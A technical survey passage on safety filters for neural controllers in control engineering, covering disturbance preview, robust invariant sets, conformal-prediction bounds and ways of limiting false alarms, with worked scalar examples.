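The lane-keeping check took under ten minutes. In other systems, including the scalar system, the growth never fully stops. Liu and Ozay studied chains like the one above, with n registers, separate limits on each register and no limit on the input. They proved that preview beyond n steps adds no safe combinations, and preview beyond n + 1 steps adds no admissible inputs. This can fail when the input is limited.

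The regret is an imperfect guide to false alarms because it concerns the most favourable preview at each state, whereas an alarm depends on the preview the car actually has. Even when the set of starting states has stopped growing at seven steps, an eighth step may show that a particular bend ends soon, making an alarm unnecessary. The exponential theorem doesn't give the rate at which alarms decrease, and the table for controller A suggests that they decrease slowly on long bends.

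### Advance notice of a change

Sometimes a sensor can announce a change, such as the start of a hill, but can't give exact future values. *Safety Control with Preview Automaton* (Liu and Ozay, 2019) treats systems that switch between modes, each with its own dynamics and disturbances. The controller knows the current mode. A *preview automaton* is a diagram with one node for each mode and an arrow for each possible switch. Each arrow is labeled with the range of advance notice the sensor may give, and each node with the shortest time the system stays in that mode. In the paper's cruise-control example, the road has one nearly level grade and two steep ones, and it must pass through the nearly level grade to get from one steep grade to the other.

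The diagram records both what the sensor will report in advance and which disturbance sequences can't happen. The second rules out some of the implausible jumps that an ordinary disturbance set allows.

In a small example with three states, the system must be in one state while the first mode is active and in another while the second is. Without notice of a mode switch, no starting state is safe, because the switch comes before the controller can move, but one step of notice gives each mode a safe state.

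The scalar system can also have two modes. The disturbance is at most 0.2 in calm weather and at most 0.5 in a storm, which may last forever. The state must be within ±2.5 when the storm begins, so if the storm can begin without notice, the state must stay within ±2.5 in calm weather too. With one step of notice, the calm-weather limit rises to ±2.75, and with five steps it rises to ±3.40, because the controller has time to bring the state within ±2.5 before the storm begins.

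Liu and Ozay prove that the safe set depends only on the shortest notice a sensor might give. If the notice varies between five and twenty steps, the safe states are the same as with exactly five, because the guarantee has to cover the shortest notice and a controller that gets more can wait. This is a harsh rule for real detectors. A detector that gives two hundred metres' warning of nearly every hill but may miss one has a guaranteed notice of zero, so the set shrinks to what it would be without the detector.

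### Testing a network that receives the preview

So far the supervisor has used the preview but controller A has not. Many learned controllers receive it as an input, especially those trained to imitate model predictive control, which plans along a reference trajectory. Liu and Ozay point out that such a reference can count as a disturbance if the state describes the error between the system and the reference. They treat the two-legged robot's footsteps this way. In lane keeping, the car's planned path can also be treated as a disturbance, because each change in the path's direction shifts the car's position relative to the path.

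For an offline test, the verifier then searches over states and previews together, and each query must use the same d₁ in the network and in the plant equation. Suppose a network for the scalar system computes

u = −0.3x − 0.5d₁.

The next state is 0.9x + 0.5d₁. For every |x| ≤ 2.5 and |d₁| ≤ 0.5, its magnitude is at most 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, and the control input never exceeds 1, so the network passes and is safe forever. If the tester instead treats the network's second input as an arbitrary number and guards separately against the worst disturbance, the condition becomes |0.9x − 0.5d₁| ≤ 2, which fails at x = 2.5 for almost every d₁. This test flags 11% of the combinations. All of these alarms are false, because they arise only when the actual disturbance differs from the one the network was given, as when it prepares for a left-hand bend and meets a right-hand one.

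A lane-keeping study from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich checks neural controllers by combining controlled invariant sets with neural network verification. It treats the sensed reference trajectory as a preview of the disturbance and constructs what it calls a non-adversarial controlled invariant set. This set captures realistic operating conditions and also includes the adversarial disturbance set. The safety question then reduces to constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. An ordinary verifier checks these constraints and returns either a certificate or a counterexample.

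In the case study, preview of the coming disturbance reduced the number of false alarms in the verifier's search for counterexamples. The verifier found counterexamples for three neural lane-keeping controllers within minutes. It finds them even when a network's ordinary performance matches that of the baseline model predictive controller, so comparing driving quality would have missed them. The study also found that the procedure scales to networks of practical size.

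The scalar example suggests why preview would help in such a search. With preview, each counterexample includes a reference trajectory as well as a state. An engineer can judge whether a road could produce that trajectory, which is much harder when the report contains only a lane position and an unspecified worst case. The search also takes into account the network's correct reactions to the preview.

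Three failures are good evidence that the search finds faults. They tell us less about whether a network of useful quality could pass.

### What preview costs

Each step of preview adds one dimension to the state for each disturbance. The lane-keeping model's state has four dimensions, but a ten-step delay and eight steps of preview raise that to 22, far more than standard polytope methods can handle.

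When the preview is no longer than the input delay, the prediction method of Liu and colleagues avoids most of this extra computation. It found the 22-dimensional set in 249 seconds. On their one-state test system, with a delay of 20 steps and a preview of 16, it took 3 seconds, compared with 27 minutes for the direct computation. When the preview is longer than the delay, one can instead grow the preview set outwards from the ordinary robust set. The result may remain smaller than the maximal set, and states in the maximal set but outside the computed one would then raise false alarms.

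A run-time supervisor can avoid storing the large set, with its p extra dimensions, by using a predictive filter that plans over the p known disturbances and requires the plan to end in the ordinary robust set. The filter must solve a planning problem at each step. Liu and Ozay prove that, under conditions like those of their main theorem, the set of starting states with a feasible plan approaches the full limit exponentially fast as the preview grows. In the scalar system, the combinations of state and known disturbances that have a feasible plan are exactly those in C_p, so the filter is no more restrictive than the large set.

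An offline test can't use this shortcut as directly, because the verifier needs a searchable description of the set. Preview also adds inputs to the network. A lane-keeping network with ten steps of preview has fourteen inputs instead of four, which makes splitting the input region into small pieces less practical.

More seriously, the guarantee now depends on the sensor. Suppose the scalar system is at x = 5.4 and the preview shows a disturbance of −0.5 for the next five steps. This combination is safe, and the strongest correction would bring the state to 2.27 after those five steps. But if the reading has the wrong sign and the disturbance is really +0.5, the state passes 8 at the fourth step despite the same correction. A supervisor without preview would have raised the alarm long before the state reached 5.4.

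Small errors are easier to handle, at least with a single step of preview. If the reading of d₁ can be wrong by up to 0.05, the supervisor must allow for the worst disturbance consistent with that reading. At x = 2.3 it can then dismiss controller A's alarm when the reading is at most 0.38, instead of 0.43. With an error of up to 0.2, the limit falls to 0.23. As the possible error grows, the test approaches the one used without preview, and the guarantee holds as long as the error bound is right. But if the supervisor takes a reading of 0.43 as exact when the disturbance is really 0.5, the next state is 2.57 and the guarantee no longer holds.

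The problem is harder with several steps of preview, because the supervisor gets a new and usually better reading of the same bend at every step and should use all of them. The theory so far assumes accurate preview. Liu and Ozay leave the noisy case to future work, explaining that it amounts to controlling a system when part of its state is known imperfectly, which is hard in general. The simple remedy is to add the largest reading error to the disturbance that the set must withstand. This keeps the guarantee but brings back some of the false alarms that preview had removed, possibly more than necessary.

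Single-step preview keeps the next state within ±2.5, the ordinary robust set, so the supervisor can fall back on the rule without preview and still guarantee safety if it detects a sensor failure in time. Longer preview lets the state leave that set based on what the sensor detects farther ahead. At x = 2.3, the two-step rule may allow a next state of 2.57, and if the camera fails at that moment, no controller can guarantee safety. An engineer who doubts the camera could use the longer preview to give the network early warning and still require every step to end inside the robust set. In the scalar example, this cautious version removes seven-eighths of controller A's flagged combinations.

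## What is gained and lost when the worst case is relaxed?

According to *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the disturbance set specifies the operating conditions under which a robust guarantee is meant to hold. Preview leaves that set unchanged. An engineer who still gets too many false alarms with preview can weaken the guarantee so that it covers fewer disturbances, holds with high probability, or allows a small violation at worst. The table starts with the relaxation that gives up the least.

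| Relaxation | What the guarantee says | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance bound that varies with the state | The system stays safe forever | At every state, the disturbance stays within the bound for that state |
| Disturbance bound learned from data | The system stays safe throughout a new run, with probability at least 1 − α | The new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs |
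| Invariance with a stated probability | The system stays safe for N steps, with probability at least 1 − δ | The engineer knows the probability distribution of the disturbances |
| Bounded violation | The state leaves the safe region by at most a stated amount | The model is right, and any excess disturbance has a known limit |
| Best effort outside the maximal set | The system stays safe while disturbances remain within a reduced set | The disturbances happen to be that mild |

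### Bounds that vary with the state

Liu extends the definition of a robust controlled invariant set to a disturbance set D(x, u) that depends on the state and the input. The rest of the definition is unchanged, so the guarantee is just as strong if the bound is right at every state. In the earlier example, where disturbances are large only near the centre of the scalar system, controller A passes everywhere in the wider set.

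If the bound depends on something else, such as the weather, the state must include that too, as in the earlier example with calm and storm modes.

Liu uses the same definition to handle noisy preview exactly. The readings become part of the state, and the next disturbance can take only values that agree with every reading of it so far. This avoids adding the largest reading error to the bound, but ten steps of preview add 55 readings to the state for each disturbance.

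The disturbance bound can also shrink while the system runs. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses an estimator to measure the disturbance and narrow the uncertainty over time. A backup controller must still be able to keep the system inside a small set under any disturbance within the original bound. The method must predict where the backup controller would take the system from the current estimate, since later measurements don't exist yet.

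Whether such a guarantee is certain depends on whether the limits it relies on are known or estimated from data. For robot arms, *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) uses an estimator whose error depends on how fast the disturbance can change. The safe set is certain to be invariant if the engineer knows a limit on that rate. If the method estimates the limit from recent data, the set is invariant only with probability 1 − α, and only if those data are representative.

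### Bounds learned from data

The usual way to turn recorded data into such a bound is *conformal prediction*. It assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. An engineer could apply it to disturbances as follows:

1. Record n runs and note the largest disturbance in each.
2. Sort these n values from smallest to largest.
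3. Use the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the disturbance bound.

With 99 runs and α = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest of the runs' largest disturbances. The largest disturbance in a new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it exceeds the bound with probability at most 5%, whatever the shape of the distribution. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the same formula to decide when a robot should switch to a fallback controller.

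*Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026) explains that a guarantee for one fixed moment isn't enough, because the controller determines when the bound is used, and the bound could fail at exactly those moments. The method therefore scores each simulated run by the smallest safety margin that would have covered every prediction error in it. The margin derived from these scores covers all the errors in a new run with probability at least 1 − ε.

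With n calibration runs, the smallest possible α is 1/(n + 1). The lowest failure probability that 99 runs can support is therefore 1%, and one in a million would take about a million runs. The stated probability is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, so a particular bound based on 99 runs with a stated failure probability of 5% may well fail in 3% or 7% of new runs.

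*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that work from camera images. One task is sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, where the outcome depends on things the robot can't see, such as the amount of oil. The plant model is a *world model*, a network that compresses the images into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list changes after each action. These numbers have no physical meaning, so no expert can say how large a disturbance to them should be.

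Seo and Bajcsy instead treat a disturbance as a deviation from the model's predicted distribution. The disturbance set contains distributions close to the prediction and excludes states unlike anything in the training data. They use conformal prediction to size the set, then train a safety filter against the worst disturbance in it.

Excluding implausible states prevents some false alarms. In one simulation, a car's steering randomly reverses direction. Driving straight past an obstacle is safe because reversing a steering command of zero changes nothing. But if the disturbance set contains impossible states, the filter may predict that the car turns into the obstacle.

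In tests with a real robot arm, modelling the disturbance reduced the failure rate under the safety filter from 44% to 13%. In a separate test, where the robot chose among several sampled actions, the success rate rose from 35% to 70%. The filter's remaining failures show that a calibrated disturbance set doesn't by itself prove safety. The filter is trained by reinforcement learning, so it only approximates the best response to the disturbances in the set.

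### Probability per step and probability per journey

If the engineer knows the distribution of the disturbances, they can state the guarantee as a probability. Schoellig and colleagues describe stochastic versions of invariance that hold in probability or in expectation. These versions usually need a time limit. If disturbances follow a normal distribution, for example, every step carries a tiny chance of an enormous disturbance, so the state is certain to leave the safe region eventually.

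Suppose the scalar system's disturbances are independent and normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.15. The table shows the results of different bounds. At ten steps a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes.

| Disturbance bound | Half-width of the set | Steps with a larger disturbance | Chance of at least one in 1,000 steps | Share of the set flagged for controller A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
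| 0.2 | 4 | 18% | almost 100% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 4.6% | almost 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.086% | 58% | 11% |
| 0.61 | 1.95 | 0.0048% | 4.7% | 24% |
| 0.66 | 1.7 | 0.0011% | 1.1% | 32% |

A bound of 0.2 gives a set 1.6 times as wide as the set for a bound of 0.5 and removes every alarm about controller A. But nearly one disturbance in five exceeds it. Even the bound of 0.5, which covers 99.9% of steps, will probably be exceeded within two minutes. With a bound of 0.66, the chance of at least one larger disturbance is about 1% in 1,000 steps but 32% in an hour.

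The figures per journey also assume that disturbances at different steps are independent. If 0.086% of steps have a disturbance above 0.5 but the steps are not independent, the chance that a 1,000-step journey has at least one such disturbance could be anywhere from 0.086% to 86%. It is lowest if all the large disturbances occur in the same few journeys, and highest if no journey has more than one.

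A disturbance above the bound invalidates the proof but doesn't necessarily cause a violation. At x = 4, the edge of the set for the bound of 0.2, the strongest correction fails only if the disturbances' combined effect exceeds 1, where each later disturbance counts less by a further factor of 1.2. If the disturbances are independent, this combined effect has a standard deviation of 0.23, so the probability that the state later passes 8 is about 1 in 200,000. The risk recurs each time the network returns the state to the edge.

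Suppose instead that a single disturbance value, drawn from the same distribution, lasts for the whole manoeuvre, as on a long bend. From x = 4, the state then passes 8 whenever this value is above 0.2, which has a probability of 9%. A large disturbance is equally likely at any given step in both cases, but the risk of failure is nearly 20,000 times higher in this one. An engineer who relaxes the bound needs to know how long disturbances last as well as how large they get.

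A weaker guarantee keeps the expected total cost of violations within a budget. Schoellig and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often uses this kind of constraint. If each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 1, the controller may be unsafe for 100 steps in 1% of runs. A budget of 0.01 is much stricter, because at most 1% of runs can then contain any violation.

### Limiting the size of a violation

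An engineer can limit how far the system goes outside the safe region rather than how often it leaves. Suppose the normal operating range of the scalar system is |x| ≤ 1.5, and a filter protects it against disturbances up to 0.5 by keeping 1.2x + u within ±1. If disturbances reach 0.6, the state can reach 1.6, but an input of −0.92 there brings 1.2x + u back to 1. The state therefore never exceeds 1.6, however long the larger disturbances continue.

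This works because ±1.5 is smaller than the maximal robust set, so the controller has spare control effort. At the edge of the maximal set it has none, so a disturbance even slightly above the assumed bound can lead to a violation later.

*Failing with Grace* (Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos, 2023) builds a limit on violations into the training of a neural network that steers a robot among obstacles. The method divides the safe positions and orientations into cells. For each cell, it uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's outputs, then computes a box that contains every state the robot could reach in one step. Training penalises any part of a box that lies outside the safe region. The method also subdivides cells whose boxes extend outside it, which tightens the boxes.

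The overlap that remains after training is a proven limit on the violation in one step. For every cell that the procedure keeps, at most a chosen area of the robot's body could end up outside the workspace. The proof assumes that the robot's dynamics are known. Engineers can also see where in the workspace a violation is possible.

Vlantis and colleagues simulated a rectangular robot moving through an H-shaped workspace. They trained three networks on 500 example trajectories, then ran 50 rounds of refinement and retraining. The overlap shrank noticeably, especially for one of the networks. For two of them, refining only the problematic cells required 50% and 60% fewer cells than a uniform grid. However, the limit covers only a single step. After a violation, the robot may be in a state that no cell covers, so the proof doesn't restrict what happens next. Vlantis and colleagues leave longer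 runs to future work.

Wabersich and colleagues obtain a lasting limit for a safety filter that uses a neural network to approximate the exact barrier function. If the approximation error is at most ε, the state converges to a region that extends beyond the invariant set by an amount that depends on ε. The engineer must prove this error bound, for example by testing a fine grid of states and limiting how fast the network's output can change between them.

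### Acting outside the maximal set

Outside the maximal robust set, no input is admissible, so an ordinary robust supervisor has nothing to offer. Yet the system may still recover if the disturbances aren't the worst possible. In the last chapter of new results in Liu's thesis, a method called *opportunistic safety* looks for the largest disturbance set that the system can still withstand and chooses an input that preserves it:

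1. Choose a scale α between 0 and 1, and split the disturbance into two parts. The first lies in αD and is hostile. The second lies in (1 − α)D, and the controller may choose it as if it were an extra input.
2. Compute the maximal robust set C_α for this imaginary system. With α = 1 it is the ordinary maximal set, and it grows as α falls.
3. At the current state x, find the largest α for which x is in C_α.
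4. Apply the input closest to the network's output that keeps the next state in that C_α.

For the scalar system, the half-width of C_α is 7.5 − 5α. At x = 3, the largest possible α is 0.9, and the system can withstand disturbances from −0.5 to 0.4. At x = 4, the largest α is 0.7, and the range is −0.5 to 0.2. At x = 7.5, the largest α is 0, and the system stays safe only if the disturbance is constant at −0.5, while beyond 7.5 a violation is inevitable.

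From a given state, the system stays safe as long as the disturbance stays within the tolerated range αD, and no controller can withstand a larger scaled copy of D. Inside the ordinary maximal set, α is 1, so the full robust guarantee remains.

In the scalar system, the best input outside the maximal set is always the strongest correction. With more states, the choice is harder. For example, correcting a car's position may worsen its heading. The scale shows which correction leaves more room for later disturbances.

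Liu computes all the sets at once by treating α as an extra, constant state. This takes more computation in advance, but solving a linear program for α and a quadratic program for the input at each step takes a similar amount of work to running the ordinary supervisor.

Liu first tested the method on a cruise controller that had to keep the gap to the car ahead between 10 and 20 metres. The tests used ten groups of 1,000 starting states, all outside the maximal set and sorted by their value of α. Each run lasted 500 steps with random disturbances. Liu measured the *safety rate*, the share of runs that never left the safe set, and the average *exit time*, the number of steps before the first violation. In every group, the opportunistic supervisor did better on both measures than the robust supervisor and an earlier safety governor. When the disturbances were 5% larger than the design assumed,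 only the opportunistic supervisor had any fully safe runs, and its average exit time was much longer than those of the other two.

In lane keeping at 30 metres per second, the opportunistic supervisor again had higher safety rates and longer exit times than the robust supervisor in every group. It did better with disturbances 50% above the design bound than the robust supervisor did with disturbances within the bound.

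The third test used a small real drone that had to visit 24 waypoints, some deliberately placed outside the safe area. With accurate measurements, both supervisors kept the drone safe. After Liu added random errors to the measurements, the opportunistic supervisor still kept it safe, while the robust one let it enter the hazardous area.

These comparisons somewhat favor the new method. In the tests, the unprotected reference controller took over whenever the robust supervisor had no admissible input. Many practical filters would instead relax their constraints and keep correcting, and Liu didn't test the method against such a filter. In the scalar system, it would apply exactly the same inputs as the new method.

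### Limiting needless interventions

Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, take a different approach. They keep a strict safety guarantee and put a probabilistic limit on how restrictive the filter can be. At each step, the filter works as follows:

1. Predict the state that the network's input would lead to.
2. From that state, sample N sequences of future inputs and simulate each one.
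3. If at least one sequence stays safe, apply the network's input and store the safest sequence as a backup.
4. If none does, apply the next input from the stored backup.

Every sampled sequence must end in a known invariant set, such as the vehicle standing still. As with a predictive safety filter, this keeps the system safe forever, provided that the network's first input passes. The sequences must be long enough for the vehicle to stop. The model leaves out disturbances, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

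A false alarm occurs when a safe sequence exists but the filter fails to sample one. Park and colleagues show that, with

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

samples, the filter has a probability of at most β of intervening when more than a fraction ε of the sequences it could draw are safe. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires 757 samples. The idea is simple: if more than 10% of possible draws are safe, 757 draws in a row are extremely unlikely to miss them all.

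The limit depends on how the filter draws its samples. If it rarely samples a safe route around an obstacle, it may intervene unnecessarily. Park and colleagues therefore use a sampler with 12 starting guesses that repel each other and so spread over different escape routes. In an obstacle course, the robot reached its goal with this sampler but got stuck with one that concentrates on a single route.

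They also counted the starting positions at which each filter intervened:

| Samples | ε | Interventions, spread-out sampler | Interventions, single-route sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 379 | 0.2 | 4,717 | 5,794 |
| 757 | 0.1 | 4,672 | 5,730 |
| 7,569 | 0.01 | 4,549 | 5,601 |

Using twenty times as many samples reduced interventions by under 4%, while changing the sampler reduced them by about 18%. With 757 samples, the single-route filter intervened at 1,058 more positions than the other filter. At least 1,058 of its interventions were false alarms, because the other filter had found a safe sequence at those positions. Both filters still satisfied the formal limit, so, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, their guarantee is not an absolute measure of restrictiveness.

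In a second test, a learned controller coordinated vehicles at a crossing without traffic lights, with 100 cases for each number of vehicles. With five vehicles, 15 cases ended in a collision without the filter and none did with it. But the filter intervened in 38 cases, at least 23 of which would have ended safely without it. With three vehicles, it intervened in 8 cases and prevented 4 collisions.

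Conformal prediction can also calibrate alarms directly. If engineers calibrate on runs that became unsafe, they can limit missed alarms. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) sets the threshold for a pilot's alert so that the system fails to warn early enough in at most a chosen fraction of unsafe flights. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors learned robot controllers, instead calibrates on successful runs to limit false alarms.

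An alarm can meet a limit on missed failures by always sounding, or a limit on false alarms by never sounding. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a test that accepts a threshold only if the calibration data support both limits. For example, to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of successful runs raise an alarm, an engineer needs at least 59 successful runs without any alarm.

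*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds an alarm from only 25 error states. The alarm goes off when a new state is closer to these than to known safe states. The method used all 25 both to recognise danger and to calibrate the alarm, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was 1 in 26, or 3.8%. Competing methods had to set aside 10 unsafe runs for calibration, which limits them to 1 in 11, or 9.1%. In a test on 500 runs, the method kept to its guaranteed miss rate and raised fewer false alarms than versions that used only the safe or only the unsafe examples.

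### When the data stop matching

All the guarantees based on calibration assume that future runs resemble past ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* acknowledges that its false-alarm limit requires exchangeable calibration and test runs, although data from new tasks aren't available at calibration time. Even when these guarantees hold, they can give little protection in rare, dangerous situations. If fewer than 1% of drives involve an emergency stop, a car that crashes in all of those drives can still satisfy a 99% guarantee.

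The learned controller can itself cause the mismatch. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) calibrates a neural network that estimates how safe each state is. The calibration measures how much the network overestimates safety and subtracts a suitable margin. But the corrected estimate makes the filter switch to its safe controller at different moments than during data collection, so the system visits different states. According to the paper, this may violate the assumption behind its guarantee.

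Kushwaha and Biron showed in their quadrotor study that this effect can be large. A robust guarantee doesn't have this weakness, because it holds at whatever states the controller visits, provided the disturbance bound is correct at those states.

One remedy is to calibrate only after training ends, using runs with the final network and filter. The power-grid method described above requires calibration and new runs to use the same controller, so retraining means collecting new data. Calibrating after training still doesn't help with rare events, or with changes in the environment after calibration.

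A robust fallback can cover those cases. *Opportunistic Intermittent Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems* (2020) lets a controller skip some of its actions while the state is inside an inner set. When the state leaves the inner set, a robust controller takes over until the state returns, so the system never leaves the larger robust set. A learned controller could have the same freedom inside an inner set, but this wouldn't remove any false alarms, because near the centre the robust set already permits every allowed input.

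The fallback helps more if it is stronger than the normal controller. Suppose the scalar system normally uses the set |x| ≤ 4, which is for the disturbance bound of 0.2. If a disturbance of 0.5 occurs at the edge of this set, the state can reach 4.3. A fallback that can apply inputs up to 1.36 instead of 1 can keep the state within ±4.3 for any further disturbances up to 0.5. The system then has the full robust guarantee, and controller A raises no alarms in normal operation.

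Many vehicles have such a reserve, because their controllers normally brake much more gently than the brakes allow. If the fallback is limited to the same inputs as the normal controller, it can guarantee safety only within ±2.5. Between 2.5 and 4, safety then depends on the disturbances being as mild as the engineer assumed.
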